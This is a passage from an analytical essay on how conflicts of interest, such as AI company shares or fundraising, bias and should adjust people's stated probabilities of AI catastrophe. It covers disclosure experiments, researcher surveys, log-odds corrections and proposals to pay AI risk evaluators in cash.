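A listener who wants to correct for a conflict needs to know how much it distorted the advice, and most people don't know this. They also tend to stay close to any number they have just heard, an effect known as *anchoring*. In an experiment that Cain describes in his dissertation, 112 students answered questions such as the population of the United States, then 281 million, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. The researchers told some students that the suggestion was random, and told others that it came from someone trying to raise their answer or from someone trying to lower it. The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

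This finding is worrying for stated probabilities of AI catastrophe. Most Americans have a rough idea of their country's population, but few people have an independent estimate of extinction risk to fall back on when they learn that a speaker owns shares.

Comparing advisers can help people discount conflicted advice. In the last of their 2011 studies, Cain and colleagues gave people advice from two advisers, one with a conflict and one without, and people put less weight on the conflicted advice. But according to Loewenstein and colleagues, this worked only when people received both pieces of advice at once, knew which adviser had the conflict, and could see that the conflicted advice was clearly biased. A newspaper can print two probabilities of AI catastrophe side by side and label the speakers' interests, but it will find it harder to show that 20% is clearly biased and 5% is not.

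Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two dice, one with prizes worth more than twice as much on average. Some advisers gained only if the person picked the worse die. When such an adviser recommended it, 52% of people agreed if they didn't know about the conflict. If the adviser disclosed it, 81% agreed, even though they trusted the advice less. They felt uncomfortable about seeming to accuse the adviser of dishonesty, or about refusing to help the adviser. The pressure was weaker when people chose in private or had time to think.

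Someone reading a post on X feels little of this pressure. A podcast host interviewing a guest face to face may feel much more, as may a legislator who has just thanked a witness for the disclosure. After a guest says "I should mention that I own shares", it can seem rude to ask whether the shares affected the estimate.

### When advisers can refuse the conflict

In all the experiments described so far, the researchers imposed the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let some advisers turn it down, but first ran a version without that choice. Each of 97 advisers saw a grid of 900 dots and knew that 409 were filled, while a partner saw only nine of the dots. Partners earned $5 for guessing within 10 of the true number. Advisers earned $5 if the partner guessed too high, and $10 if the guess was at least 100 too high. Advisers who had to disclose their incentives overstated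 the number by 92 on average, compared with 29 for those who did not. This roughly repeats the coin-jar result with a different task and a wider mix of people.

The researchers then let advisers choose between earning $5 if their partner guessed accurately and accepting a conflict of interest, which paid $10 if the partner guessed at least 100 too high.

| Experiment | Disclosure | Advisers who took the conflict | Partners who guessed within 10 |
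|---|---|---|---|
| 101 pairs from Pittsburgh | None | 63% | 14% |
| | Mandatory | 33% | 35% |
| 248 pairs of alumni and students | None | 39% | 30% |
| | Mandatory | 16% | 51% |
| | Voluntary | 24% | 52% |

When advisers could refuse the conflict, disclosure helped the audience, mainly because fewer advisers had a reason to mislead them. Disclosing an avoidable conflict, unlike an unavoidable one, reveals that the adviser chose to profit from bad advice, and people dislike admitting that. Advisers who refuse can truthfully say that they have no conflict, and partners who heard this trusted them more. Money alone does not explain the refusals. In the Pittsburgh experiment, advisers who took the conflict earned almost twice as much as those who refused, and three-quarters of those who refused gave an ethical reason.

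Among the advisers who took the conflict anyway, disclosure did not detectably increase exaggeration. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that people who choose a conflict find it harder to excuse themselves for exaggerating than people who have no choice. This is plausible, but only 17 advisers in the Pittsburgh experiment took the conflict knowing they would have to disclose it, too few to rule out a substantial effect of disclosure.

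Voluntary disclosure worked about as well as mandatory disclosure, probably because the researchers told partners whenever an adviser had declined to disclose. Every adviser who refused the conflict disclosed that they had, and 55% of those who accepted it disclosed that too. Ordinary audiences often don't notice when a speaker has said nothing about their interests, so printing "declined to disclose" would help them.

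A professor offered a consulting fee by an AI company is in much the same position as these advisers, and might refuse the fee if every later interview had to mention it. People can also avoid some existing conflicts by selling shares, but someone whose sister works at a chip maker has no similar choice. The dot experiments didn't let advisers stay silent, as every public speaker can. A disclosure rule might lead some people to refuse money and others to stop stating a probability, and the experiments can't show which response would be more common.

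### How much trust a disclosed interest costs

The laboratory experiments used students and jars. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) surveyed economists and a representative sample of 1,500 American adults to learn how people react to the kinds of conflict that researchers actually have. About 18% of the leading economists they contacted replied, as did 8% of the other economists.

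Each participant read about nine research findings, all supposedly from papers in respected journals, and rated how much they believed each one. They then learned of a randomly varied conflict of interest, such as a consulting fee, and said how it changed their trust. Trust fell by 28% on average. For the economics findings alone, it fell by 34% among the public, 29% among ordinary economists and 25% among leading ones.

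The researchers also estimated a "discount" of 39%, the loss of value compared with an identical paper that has no conflict. The two figures differ because readers who know nothing about an author already allow for a possible conflict. Suppose a paper without a conflict is worth 100, a conflicted one is worth 61, and readers expect 39% of papers to be conflicted. They value an unlabeled paper at about 85, the weighted average. When they learn that it is conflicted, its value falls from 85 to 61, a drop of 28%, although it is worth 39% less than a paper without a conflict. In general, if r is the fall in trust and λ is the share of papers that readers expect to be conflicted, the discount is r / (1 − λ(1 − r)).

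| Author's interest | Fall in trust | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| Research grant from an interested company | 34% | 35% |
| Consulting fee from an interested company | 40% | 41% |
| Currently seeking a seat on a company board | 42% | 47% |
| Company that supplied the data may review the paper first | 52% | 58% |
| Author's earlier book argued the same way | 12% | 13% |
| Party membership and large political donations | 17% | 16–18% |

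Disclosing a financial interest would therefore probably reduce trust in someone who states a probability of AI catastrophe much more than disclosing a reputation at stake or a commitment to a cause. Lab employees would then lose more trust than advocates and professional skeptics, whether or not owning shares distorts judgment more than a career spent defending one position. The survey did not test the effect of a fundraising interest.

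The size of a payment had little effect on trust. A $10,000 consulting fee reduced trust by 37%, and a $1 million fee reduced it by 44%. If people react to shares the same way, a founder with $24 billion and a researcher with $10 million could lose similar amounts of trust.

Economists were also more lenient toward their own field. When a paper on financial trading was by someone who had received $1 million in consulting fees, trust fell by 15% among financial economists and 36% among specialists in competition and industry. When a paper on supermarket mergers was by a paid expert witness, trust fell by 39% among the financial economists and 23% among the competition and industry specialists. Similarly, 78% of economists said their own past disclosures had been adequate, but only 2% said without qualification that economists' disclosures generally were. AI researchers might likewise be the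 people least troubled by another AI researcher's shares in an AI company.

The author's politics also affected reactions. Trust fell by 32% when a Republican author reported that access to abortion had no effect on women's earnings, but did not change significantly when a Republican reported that access raised them. People seem to give some credit for a statement against interest, at least when they can tell which result the author would have preferred. They often can't tell when the author's interest is in AI shares.

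### The model behind the 39%

Barrios and colleagues derive the discount from a model of how a rational reader learns from a study. Let π be the probability that a claim is true before the study, α the chance that an honest study supports a false claim, and 1 − β the chance that it supports a true one. After an honest study supports the claim, its probability is:

(1 − β)π / [(1 − β)π + α(1 − π)]

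A conflict adds a bias, u, which is the chance that a study that would otherwise have failed to support the claim supports it anyway. The probability then becomes:

[(1 − β)π + βπu] / [(1 − β)π + βπu + (α + (1 − α)u)(1 − π)]

The researchers tried the model on studies of *quantitative easing*, in which central banks buy bonds to stimulate the economy. All the papers by central bank staff reported a significant effect on output, compared with half of the others, so they set u at 0.5. With π = 0.5, α = 0.05 and 1 − β = 0.8, an honest study raises the probability from 50% to 94%, but a biased one raises it only to 63%. Since about 60% of these papers had central bank authors, a reader who didn't know who wrote a paper should put the probability at about 76%. Learning that the author works for a central bank should reduce trust by 16%. In the closest case in the survey, learning that the author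 was a former expert witness for the US Department of Justice reduced trust by 14.5%.

That match is encouraging, but the 39% depends on several debatable choices. Respondents chose phrases, which the researchers then converted to percentages, counting "somewhat" less trust as a 20% fall and "seriously" less as 50%. When they used GPT-4 Omni, an OpenAI model, to convert the phrases, the results were 50% and 75%, which would make all the falls much larger.

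The value of λ is also a guess about what readers expect. The researchers set λ at 39%, the share of papers in the *American Economic Review* with a potential conflict. At another journal the share was 29%, which would give a discount of about 35%. If readers expected no conflicts, the discount would be 28%, and if they expected conflicts in 80% of papers, it would be 66%.

Stucke and Bentley, responding on the website ProMarket to a 2024 version of the paper, object that counting conflicted papers misses how bias spreads. An influential biased study can shape a whole branch of research, and later authors who rely on it may have no conflict themselves. They call this a *founder effect*. The same could easily happen with AI risk if a lab founder says 10% and a hundred commentators with no shares repeat it, since they can all truthfully disclose that they have no stake. Barrios and colleagues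 also used GPT-4 Omni to check the survey, and Stucke and Bentley doubt that a language model is a good check.

The model also treats a claim as either true or false. A stated probability of 10% is neither, so a 39% discount doesn't reduce it to 6.1%. The discount describes how much a piece of evidence should change the reader's view, and calculating a corrected probability takes other steps.

### What readers of medical research do

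People may say they distrust an author with a conflict of interest without changing their behavior. Evidence from medical journals is mixed. Leuz, Malani and colleagues (2023), in *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?*, studied more than 17,000 articles published in seven journals between 1988 and 2008. Articles with disclosed industry ties received more citations than the rest, but this may be because drug companies seek out the best researchers, whose work would be cited often anyway.

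To get around this, the researchers looked at authors who had to disclose a conflict because a journal changed its policy. They found that the disclosure reduced citations to an article the same author had already published. The older article's quality could not have changed, so this is fairly good evidence that other researchers discounted the work. Disclosed ties also made an article 7% to 16.5% less likely to appear on a list of recommended research for family doctors. Barrios and colleagues think this figure understates the distrust, because leaving out a powerful author's paper is a visible snub. In economics, though, they found no significant difference in citations between papers with and without potential conflicts.

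The largest field experiment found that disclosure had no effect on peer reviewers' recommendations. In *The impact of revealing authors’ conflicts of interests in peer review*, John and colleagues (2019) randomly determined whether 885 reviewers at a medical journal saw authors' disclosures when assessing 1,480 manuscripts. According to Carnegie Mellon's announcement, Maderer's *Study* (2019), disclosure did not change the reviewers' ratings of methods, conclusions or objectivity either.

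Yet doctors who read descriptions of drug trials in an experiment found industry-funded results less credible than equally rigorous government-funded ones, according to The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*. One likely reason for the difference is that an experiment draws attention to the funding, while a reviewer usually has a whole manuscript to think about. Reviewers can also examine the methods, but someone who hears a "20%" chance of catastrophe has none to examine, so the disclosure might matter more if the listener notices it.

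### Cain and Banker on the favorable experiments

Some laboratory studies have found that disclosure reduces bias even when advisers can't avoid the conflict. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that these results depend on making it "unrealistically clear" that the adviser is lying. In one study, advisers knew that the true value lay within a narrow range, and many gave figures outside it. The audience then learned the range, so when those advisers made disclosures in the next round, they had already been shown to have lied. In another, the audience could choose to punish bad advice, and the experimental system then automatically identified and fined the liars.

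Real advisers usually have *plausible deniability*, meaning nobody can show that they didn't believe their own advice. Many do believe it. A doctor who takes money from a drug company may sincerely think its drug is best, in which case the audience has no lie to detect.

The argument is persuasive, though Cain is defending his own experiments against rivals. The article declares no conflicts of interest, but it arguably should have mentioned his stake in those experiments by the standard Barrios and colleagues tested, which counts an author's earlier book as a stake.

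The criticism also applies partly to Sah and Loewenstein's encouraging results. Their advisers knew the exact number of dots, so anyone who accepted the conflict could see that earning the $10 would require a false answer. An engineer who accepts shares in an AI company, by contrast, may sincerely expect to remain objective and so see no reason to refuse them.

### Applying the results to AI risk

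None of these experiments used a claim about AI risk, so applying their results to a probability of catastrophe takes some judgment. The finding that audiences correct too little probably applies best. The experiments found this with coins, houses and population figures, and people have even less independent knowledge of extinction risk. Feedback might teach audiences to correct better, but they get none on a probability of catastrophe. Feedback also did not obviously help in the coin-jar experiment, where estimators learned the true values in the last three rounds and earned slightly less than before.

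The finding that disclosure makes speakers exaggerate is harder to apply. Conflicted advisers in the experiments knew that higher guesses paid better, whereas an AI lab employee may not know whether a frightening figure would raise or lower the value of their shares. A charity raising money, or a chip maker, has a clearer incentive. The advisers were also anonymous. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect, and still concluded that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse. But public figures who have said 10% for years would have to explain a sudden rise to 20%, so concern for their reputation should restrain them more than it restrained advisers in a short experiment. On the other hand, they could plausibly deny exaggerating, since somebody sincerely holds almost any probability of AI catastrophe.

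The 28% fall in trust may be much too large for this subject, because many people already assume that anyone who talks about AI risk has something to gain. Under the model, if listeners expect 90% of speakers to have a conflict, and value a conflicted speaker's testimony 39% less, disclosing a conflict reduces their trust by only 6%. Disclosure would most affect the few speakers who have no conflict, because saying so would raise the value of their testimony by more than half, if listeners believed them.

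Researchers could test much of this cheaply. They could show people the same 10% estimate with no disclosure, with "I own shares in an AI company", or with that disclosure and an explanation that a pause would hurt those shares, then ask them for their own probability. To study speakers, they could collect AI researchers' private estimates, then ask each researcher for a figure to publish, telling a random half that their financial interests would appear beside it.

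## How much to adjust a figure for a known interest

A reader who learns that a speaker owns AI shares or depends on donations must decide how far to adjust the speaker's probability, and in which direction. In experiments, people who adjusted by instinct corrected too little. To adjust deliberately, the reader needs an estimate of the bias and a rule for combining the speaker's figure with their own.

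### How far interests move conclusions in other fields

The best evidence that financial interests are associated with convenient conclusions comes from medicine. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favorable results and 1.34 times as likely to reach favorable conclusions. If half of the independent studies favored a product, about two-thirds of the sponsored ones would. The sponsored studies did about as well on standard quality checks, so any bias probably came from less visible choices, such as which rival treatment to test against.

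Researchers' personal financial ties show a similar pattern. In a 2017 study of 195 drug trials, Ahn and colleagues found that lead investigators had financial ties to the drug's maker in 76% of the trials with positive results and 49% of those with negative results. After adjusting for who funded the trial, the odds of a positive result were about 3.6 times as high when the lead investigator had such ties. In nutrition research, Lesser and colleagues found that studies funded entirely by industry had about seven times the odds of a favorable conclusion, though their data were compatible with anything from 1.3 to 46 times.

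These are associations, and bias is only one explanation. Companies may choose to fund the drugs most likely to work.

Film reviews provide a good counterexample. DellaVigna and Hermle (2017), in *Does Conflict of Interest Lead to Biased Coverage?*, studied newspapers and magazines whose owners also owned film studios, such as the Wall Street Journal, which shared an owner, News Corp, with 20th Century Fox. They compared these outlets' reviews of their sister studio's films with other outlets' reviews, allowing for differences in taste, and found no bias. They could rule out a bias as small as one extra star out of four for every 13 films.

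DellaVigna and Hermle credit reputation and competition. A reader who sees a bad film after a glowing review can blame the critic, and can compare the review with a dozen others. Nobody can check a probability of AI catastrophe this way. The medical studies are therefore probably the better guide for a speaker whose interest clearly points one way, such as a chip maker or a charity raising money. They are a worse guide to lab employees, because a drug company always wants its drug to work, while owning company shares can push an employee's stated probability up or down.

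No one seems to have directly measured how much an interest shifts people's stated probabilities of AI catastrophe. Bosten and Kleinberg say that the effects of industry ties on language research are still unknown, and suggest comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company. The same comparison would suit stated probabilities.

### Two surveys with different answers

When groups with different interests give different probabilities, the gap may not be due to those interests alone. In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in work on existential risk, gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment. AI Impacts' latest survey of AI researchers, published in September 2026, had a median of 10%. Many of the summit's attendees work for organizations that depend on donors'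 concern about the danger, which may explain some of the difference.

| | Summit attendees | AI Impacts' survey |
|---|---|---|
| Date of answers | February 2026 | December 2024 |
| Number of answers | 59 | 1,489 |
| Outcome | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment |
| Cause | Any | AI |
| Deadline | 2100 | None in the general version |
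| Median | 25% | 10% |
| Mean | 34% | 18% |
| Middle half of answers | 14% to 50% | 1% to 25% |

The summit's question didn't mention AI or include the word "severe", and attendees disagreed about what counted as disempowerment. One attendee wrote that most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilization collapsed. One put extinction alone below 10%. These differences would tend to raise the summit's figures, though the question's deadline would tend to lower them. AI Impacts used three versions of its question, including one about losing control of AI. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the mean across all three was almost the same as for the general version.

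The 14 months between the December 2024 survey and the summit survey could also account for a good part of the gap, since the median answer to AI Impacts' general question rose from 5% to 10% between its 2023 and 2024 surveys.

Even if both surveys had asked identical questions on the same day, we could not read the gap as bias, because the two groups were selected differently. The summit gathered people who had already chosen to work on existential risk, and the results include only those who agreed to share their answers. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at one of six leading venues, regardless of their views on the danger. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of their answers as 1%, 10% and 25%. (He discloses that an AI company sponsored the post, but the quartiles are not his own estimate, so they need no correction for that.) If a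 summit invited only the more worried half of these researchers, its median would be 25%, the same as the one observed, even if nobody's interests had influenced their answers.

An audience at Harvard differed even more from the researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used a question adapted from AI Impacts' 2023 survey and found a median of about 50% before the event, compared with 5% among the researchers. Few people in the audience can have had jobs that depended on donors. The wording and answer scale differed slightly, and more than two years had passed, but much of the gap probably arose because people worried about AI are more likely to attend a talk about it.

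AI Impacts' sample also has selection problems beyond its low response rate. Portfolio reports that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew its list from. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues paid participants in the 2023 survey and gave few hints about the content beforehand, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports no sign that non-response changed the results much. But participants who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. They may have become worried by thinking about the risk, or thought about it because they were already worried, and some may also have built careers on it.

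Grace and colleagues also cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which several groups estimated the probability of extinction from AI by 2100. The median was 4.75% among general existential-risk experts, 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The medians of the first two groups, whose interests differ most obviously, were fairly close, although there were only 15 existential-risk experts.

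### Industry and academic researchers

A split by employer would be more informative, since industry researchers are more likely to own AI shares. Portfolio's account of the latest AI Impacts survey does not include one. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on a different survey, in which 3% of researchers named existential risk when asked what worried them most about AI. The proportion was similar in industry and academia.

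That is mild evidence against a large effect of employment, but someone can put extinction at 10% and still worry more about misinformation. Equal averages could also hide opposite biases among people in industry, or a bias offset by who joins and who leaves. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he would quit if he didn't believe his work reduced the risks, while Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI needed real government oversight, according to SMARTmania. The views of a lab's staff therefore reflect who stays as well as how the job affects them.

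People draw conclusions from such gaps anyway. One survey found that AI experts expected AI to raise economic growth more than economists, superforecasters and the public did. In *How fast is AI going to develop?*, Klement attributed this partly to "talking your own book", or promoting one's own investments. He may be right, but people who expect AI to transform the economy are also more likely to become AI experts. The survey also grouped industry specialists with policy experts, who may own no AI shares.

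### The correction in log-odds

No survey measures the size of the bias, so a reader has to assume a size and see how much the adjusted probability depends on it. Log-odds are convenient for this because any shift in log-odds gives a probability between 0% and 100%, whereas subtracting five percentage points from a stated probability of 3% would give a negative number. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, negative below it and positive above it.

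Suppose a reader starts at 5%, and a speaker who seems about as reliable as the reader says 20%.

1. Convert both figures. The reader's 5% becomes ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94, and the speaker's 20% becomes ln(0.20/0.80) = −1.39.
2. Average them with equal weights, which gives −2.17.
3. Convert back with p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the average. The result is 10.3%.

Suppose the speaker raises money by warning about AI, and the reader thinks this has raised the reported log-odds by 0.5. The corrected log-odds are −1.39 − 0.5 = −1.89, or 13.2%. Averaging −1.89 with the reader's −2.94 gives −2.42, or 8.2%. The 0.5 is an assumption that the interest multiplied the speaker's odds by about 1.65.

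If the reader can't tell which way the interest pushes the figure, as with many lab employees' shares, there is no known bias to subtract, but the reader can give the speaker's figure less weight. A standard rule weights each figure by 1 divided by its *error variance*, the average squared distance from the right answer. If the reader assumes that the interest doubles the speaker's error variance, the weights are in the ratio 1 to ½, so the reader's own figure gets two-thirds and the speaker's gets one-third. In log odds, the result is ⅔ × (−2.94) + ⅓ × (−1.39) = −2.43, or 8.1%.

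| Assumed effect of the interest | Speaker's corrected figure | Speaker's weight | Reader's new figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | ½ | 10.3% |
| Raised the report by 0.5 | 13.2% | ½ | 8.2% |
| Raised the report by 1 | 8.4% | ½ | 6.5% |
| Direction unknown, variance doubled | 20% | ⅓ | 8.1% |
| Raised the report by 0.5, and variance doubled | 13.2% | ⅓ | 7.0% |

The last row suits a reader who knows the direction of the bias but is very unsure of its size.

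Doubling the variance is a stronger assumption than it looks. An interest that is equally likely to raise or lower a report by 0.5 in log-odds adds 0.5², or 0.25, to the variance, which doubles it only if the speaker's ordinary error is also about 0.5. But in AI Impacts' survey, the quartiles of 1% and 25% are 3.5 apart in log-odds, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.6 if the answers follow a bell curve. If speakers' ordinary errors, and the reader's, are that large, a shift of 0.5 in an unknown direction changes the result only from 10.3% to 10.2%. Readers should probably worry less about interests of unknown direction than the 8.1% suggests.

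The method also assumes that the reader and speaker make independent errors and have seen much the same evidence. A speaker who has seen alarming unpublished test results deserves more weight than one who has read only the same papers as the reader, regardless of what shares either speaker owns.

Before correcting for an interest, the reader should check that both figures refer to the same event and period. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly reported that Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction above 10% "within the next decade", but the summary at the top said "this decade". If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, the chance of extinction between September 2026 and the end of 2030 would be about 4.4%. The difference is about 0.9 in log-odds, larger than the assumed correction for the fundraiser's interest.

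The way a question is asked can change an estimate far more than any plausible correction for shares or donations. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when people had seen examples of other unlikely events.

### A low figure from someone who profits from calm

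The same method applies when the speaker's interest favors a low figure. Suppose the head of a chip company says 1%, and the reader still starts at 5%. The speaker's log-odds are −4.60. Averaging them with the reader's −2.94 gives −3.77, or 2.3%.

If the reader thinks the interest in selling chips lowered the report by 0.5 in log-odds, the corrected figure is −4.10, or 1.6%. The average is then −3.52, or 2.9%. This correction changes the odds by the same factor as the fundraiser's, although it raises the probability by less than one percentage point and the fundraiser's lowered it by almost seven.

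The method fails for a stated probability of 0%, like the one Jensen Huang gave for the world ending by 2030, because its log-odds are minus infinity. Adding 0.5 leaves them unchanged, and averaging would give 0% however little weight the reader gave the speaker. The reader has to decide what the speaker meant. If 0% means 1%, the average before correction is 2.3%, and if it means 0.1%, the average is 0.7%. That choice matters more than the correction, so an interviewer would do better to ask for a number above zero than for more detail about the speaker's shares.

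### Statements against interest

A statement that goes against the speaker's interest deserves more trust than the same statement from someone who stands to gain by it. It is less clear that the reader should move the figure further in the direction that is inconvenient for the speaker.

American courts use similar reasoning when they admit certain second-hand statements. A statement qualifies if it was so contrary to the speaker's interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. This is a reason to think the speaker was sincere, but not that the truth is even worse than the speaker admitted.

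Suppose the head of the chip company says 20% instead of 1%. The reader has no reason to lower the figure, since the executive's interest favors a low one. If the executive ignored that interest, 20% is the right figure to use, and the reader ends at 10.3%. An upward correction makes sense only if the executive would have given a higher figure without the interest. With a correction of 0.5, the 20% becomes 29% and the reader ends at 12.8%.

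Before correcting a figure upward, the reader should therefore have grounds for thinking that stating a high figure would harm the speaker's interests, that it wouldn't bring a larger benefit, and that the speaker has partly given in to the pressure to state a lower one. Evidence for the last is rare. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post in which Jacob Coxon claims that senior people at the labs tone down their fears in public. This is some evidence, but it may not apply to a researcher who posts bluntly on X.

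Hubinger's estimate does not clearly meet these conditions. The warning could have raised or lowered the value of his shares, and his field gets more attention when people fear AI. If a reader starts at 5%, treats his "above 10%" as exactly 10%, and averages the two in log-odds with equal weight, the result is 7.1%. Raising his figure by 0.5 in log-odds first would make the result 8.9%, and lowering it by 0.5 would make it 5.6%. It seems best to leave his figure uncorrected, perhaps giving it slightly less weight. Readers can reasonably trust his admission that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence more than they would trust a reassurance from him.

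The direction is easier to judge when someone revises an estimate against their own interest. A charity that raises money on the danger and lowers its estimate from 30% to 5% is probably sincere, and so is a well-known skeptic who raises an estimate from 1% to 10%. A reader who thinks embarrassment made either revision smaller could move the new figure a little further from the old one.

### Common mistakes

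Readers most easily go wrong by correcting only the people they disagree with. Suppose our reader at 5% hears 20% from the fundraiser and 1% from the chip executive, and gives all three figures equal weight. If the reader corrects both speakers by 0.5, the corrections cancel and the result is 4.9%, the same as with no correction. Correcting only the fundraiser gives 4.1%, and correcting only the executive gives 5.7%. Two readers who start with the same figure and hear the same speakers could therefore reach different results, each believing they had allowed for bias. Readers can guard against this by choosing the size of the correction for each kind of interest before hearing the figures.

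Readers can also correct more than once for the same interest. A campaigner's salary, book and donation drive may all depend on public alarm, but they are largely one reason to give a high figure. Subtracting 0.5 from the natural log-odds for each would cut a stated 20% to 5.3% and discard most of the campaigner's judgment.

The same error can occur when several people share an interest. If ten employees of one charity each say 20%, the reader might subtract 0.5 from each to correct for their employer. Subtracting another 0.5 from the average for the same reason would count the bias twice. Their shared employer is, however, a reason to count them as fewer than ten independent speakers. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of all ten is only about as informative as 1.8 independent speakers.

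A discounted figure can still be evidence of more danger. After the correction, the fundraiser's 20% becomes 13.2%, which should raise the reader's figure from 5% to 8.2%. The statement would be evidence of *less* danger only if the interest had raised the reported log-odds by more than 1.56, which multiplies the odds by almost five. A reader might believe the effect was that large if a speaker who always says 50% now says 20%, but few disclosed interests would justify that belief on their own.

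Adjusting the figure may not change what anyone should do. One commenter on Hanania's post argued that policy should be very similar whether the chance of human extinction is 2% or 17%, because both are far too high. Someone who agrees has little reason to argue about whether a fundraiser's estimate of 20% should be 13%.

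## When the interest should be removed instead of disclosed

Removing a conflict of interest may be better than disclosing it when a company will rely on the probability to decide whether to release a model. Readers can discount a biased probability they hear in an interview, but discounting it after a release doesn't undo the company's decision. The main ways of removing the interest all leave part of it in place.

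| Option | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Cash pay instead of shares | Future gains and losses from new grants of shares | Salary, career, friends at work, shares from earlier jobs |
| Divestment (selling the shares) | Present holdings | Shares yet to vest, relatives' shares, friends |
| A pledge to donate shares | Personal profit from the pledged part | The wish to have more to give |
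| Recusal (withdrawing from a decision) | The person's vote on an official estimate | The interest itself, and informal influence |
| Resignation | Salary, unvested shares, most of the employer's control over what the person says | Vested shares, friends, the interests of the next employer |

### Paying risk evaluators in cash

In *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (2024), Adam Scholl proposed that AI companies pay cash instead of shares to the employees who decide whether new models are safe to build and release. Nearly everyone at an AI company, including these employees, receives much of their pay in shares. The shares would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models, so the employees whose job is to raise the alarm could lose huge sums by raising it.

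The direction of bias is much clearer for an internal evaluator who holds shares in the company than for someone making a public warning. Evan Hubinger's post could have raised or lowered the value of his shares, but an internal finding that a model is too dangerous to release delays revenue, which hurts the shares. A disastrous release would hurt them too, but perhaps only after the evaluator had sold them.

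Paying evaluators in cash would be cheap. One commenter on *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* estimated that large labs paid mid-level engineers and researchers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in shares. Replacing the shares of a thousand such employees with cash would cost about $600 million a year, but only a small fraction of staff evaluate risks. At the same rates, replacing the shares of fifty evaluators would cost about $28 million a year, which was roughly four hours of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A company short of cash could sell the shares it would have granted and pay its staff with the proceeds, as *Startup Equity* suggests for young companies in general.

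Evaluators may still dislike getting cash instead of shares, because shares worth the same as the cash on the day of the grant will be worth far more a few years later if the company does well. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, evaluators could use the cash to buy some, so the company would also have to forbid them to own shares.

Deciding who counts as an evaluator is harder. The most obvious candidates are senior executives, safety staff and "red-teamers", who attack a model to find its weaknesses. One commenter would have preferred that no technical or policy employee held ordinary shares, but thought this might cost too much. A narrow definition leaves the evaluator reporting to a manager whose shares would fall if the evaluation went badly. It also makes changing jobs awkward, since an engineer who wanted to spend a year testing models would first have to sell their shares.

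Two other suggestions in the discussion seem less practical. "Windfall equity" would pay out only if AI was safely and massively improving the world, but someone would have to decide when that had happened. Another commenter wanted to pay evaluators nothing until events proved them right, then give them a huge prize. This would reward alarming predictions, and an evaluator who correctly predicted extinction could not collect the prize.

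### Scholl's objection to Joe Carlsmith's shares

Scholl raised the issue again in November 2025, when the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help write the document that describes how its AI model, Claude, should behave. In an essay announcing the move, Carlsmith put the probability that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future in double digits. He also thought there was a serious chance that Anthropic would cause the disaster or play an important part in it.

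Carlsmith wrote that Anthropic shares could distort his judgment, and disclosed that he already owned other AI stocks. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or watch the shares fall. Scholl asked why Carlsmith was willing to take the shares at all. Scholl thought that someone evaluating how Claude should behave should, as a basic precaution, not stand to lose a fortune by concluding that further training was unsafe. In Scholl's view, Carlsmith would ideally sell the other AI stocks too, though an employee has much more influence over the value of their own company.

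Carlsmith agreed that the shares created a conflict of interest. They could bias his beliefs, and even if they didn't, what was best for a shareholder might not be best for the world. But he wasn't willing to turn down that much money casually. He could donate a lot of it, and he also cared about security, the freedom to change jobs or fund his own projects, helping his family and perhaps raising children. Even without the shares, he would have a salary that he might not want to risk by annoying people. He decided to accept the shares for now and reconsider as he learned more about the job.

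He was also unsure what the general rule should be. Safety staff would lose little if their company gave them the same total pay in cash instead of shares. If it didn't, and colleagues expected them to refuse their shares anyway, they would take a very large pay cut, and those who care about both safety and money might choose to work on making AI more powerful instead. This is a good argument against leaving the decision to individual conscience, but it supports Scholl's original proposal, under which the employer makes up the lost pay.

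Another Anthropic employee who owned shares attributed a "tiny tiny fraction" of their bias to them. The employee listed stronger influences, including friends, a secure and prestigious job, and the pleasure of being an insider, and thought that even living in Berkeley or San Francisco probably mattered ten times as much as the shares. The employee had never noticed thinking about the shares when arguing inside the company for steps that would cost it money.

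A commenter replied to the last point that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. This is a fair reply, since motivated belief would feel the same as having no bias. The comparison with friendship is more plausible, but it isn't a reason to keep the shares, because people can sell shares much more easily than replace their friends. Another participant thought employees should refuse the shares and also make an explicit plan for resisting the views of the people around them.

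### Does a stake make a warning more credible?

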